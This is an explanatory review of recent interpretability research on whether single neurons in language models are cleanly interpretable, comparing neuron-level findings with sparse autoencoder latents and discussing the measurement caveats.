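Most researchers had set neurons aside because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the original view, treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that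 about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

The essay explains most of the apparent mixing as gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such a neuron is hard to classify under the usual scheme for latents, because it starts as token-level and ends up responding to a meaning, with no obvious point at which it changes category.

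InceptionV1, an early image classifier, provides further evidence. It had almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but when Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger ones, separate neurons covered specific kinds. This looks like feature splitting, except that the number of car neurons is a property of the network, even if another network would have a different number. The number of car latents depends on a dictionary that researchers add afterwards.

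Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure. It depends on the weakest activation one counts and on how broadly one defines a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The audit also needs a control, because latents from untrained networks can receive readable labels too. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), compares neurons with random directions and argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable.

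The claim about sparsity depends on how one measures it. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the companion's figures come from one model, where keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts active on each token raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. For the same increase in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, so a larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons but is harder to read in full. Being able to read some parts of a network is also far from being able to read all of it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model that anyone understands at under 0.01%, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

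*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November 2026, puts more weight on what neurons do. Shone and Dunlap interpret the vector that each neuron adds to the activation, and test these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Recalling a single fact involved many neurons, but they generally represented concepts related to that fact.

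Their example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the output "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is simple. The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes in a single case, so the same neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts. The figure also can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, which describes neurons over many texts.

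Readable neurons have some practical use. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

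### Whether neurons and latents agree independently

Single words, first letters, position, grammar, topics and confidence all appear as categories among both SAE features and single neurons. An SAE's dictionary size, sparsity rule or seed cannot have produced the neuron families, because no SAE was used to find them. This overlap is therefore better evidence than agreement between two SAEs that the categories are not artifacts of the SAE method.

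However, the neuron and latent categories are less alike than their names. Alphabet neurons respond to letters in the current token, while the dense alphabet latents promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. The semanticneuron family is also too broad to support the distinction between contextual and abstract latents, and Gurnee and colleagues found it the hardest to test automatically.

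A standard SAE latent fires when its input crosses a flat boundary. A GPT-2 neuron responds in nearly the same way, with a slightly smoother threshold, so both tend to cut a curved family into pieces. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found to carry out Llama's addition fall into clusters, one for each period, so even here the natural unit is the cluster, not the single neuron.

The two sets of findings may also have a common cause. An activation contains the sum of the neurons' contributions, so if a neuron fires rarely and strongly, an SAE can reduce its error efficiently by learning a latent along the neuron's output vector. That latent would be a copy of the neuron, so it would confirm that the neuron matters but would not be independent evidence for the category. Researchers could check for this by excluding latents that point along a neuron's output vector and seeing whether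 the same categories remain among the others.

The labels can also create agreement. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons with several hundred tests based on the vocabulary and on a program that tags grammar, so they were bound to find families that such tests can detect. People who label latents bring similar expectations.

The evidence for the entropy category depends least on such labels. Gurnee and colleagues identified one of these neurons by its large weights, which had almost no direct effect on any token's score. When they fixed its strength at higher values, the predictions became less certain through the same rescaling step that explains nullspace latents. In some cases a higher strength made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated. But both methods define the category by a measurable effect on the output, so neither needs a judge to decide what the passages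 have in common.
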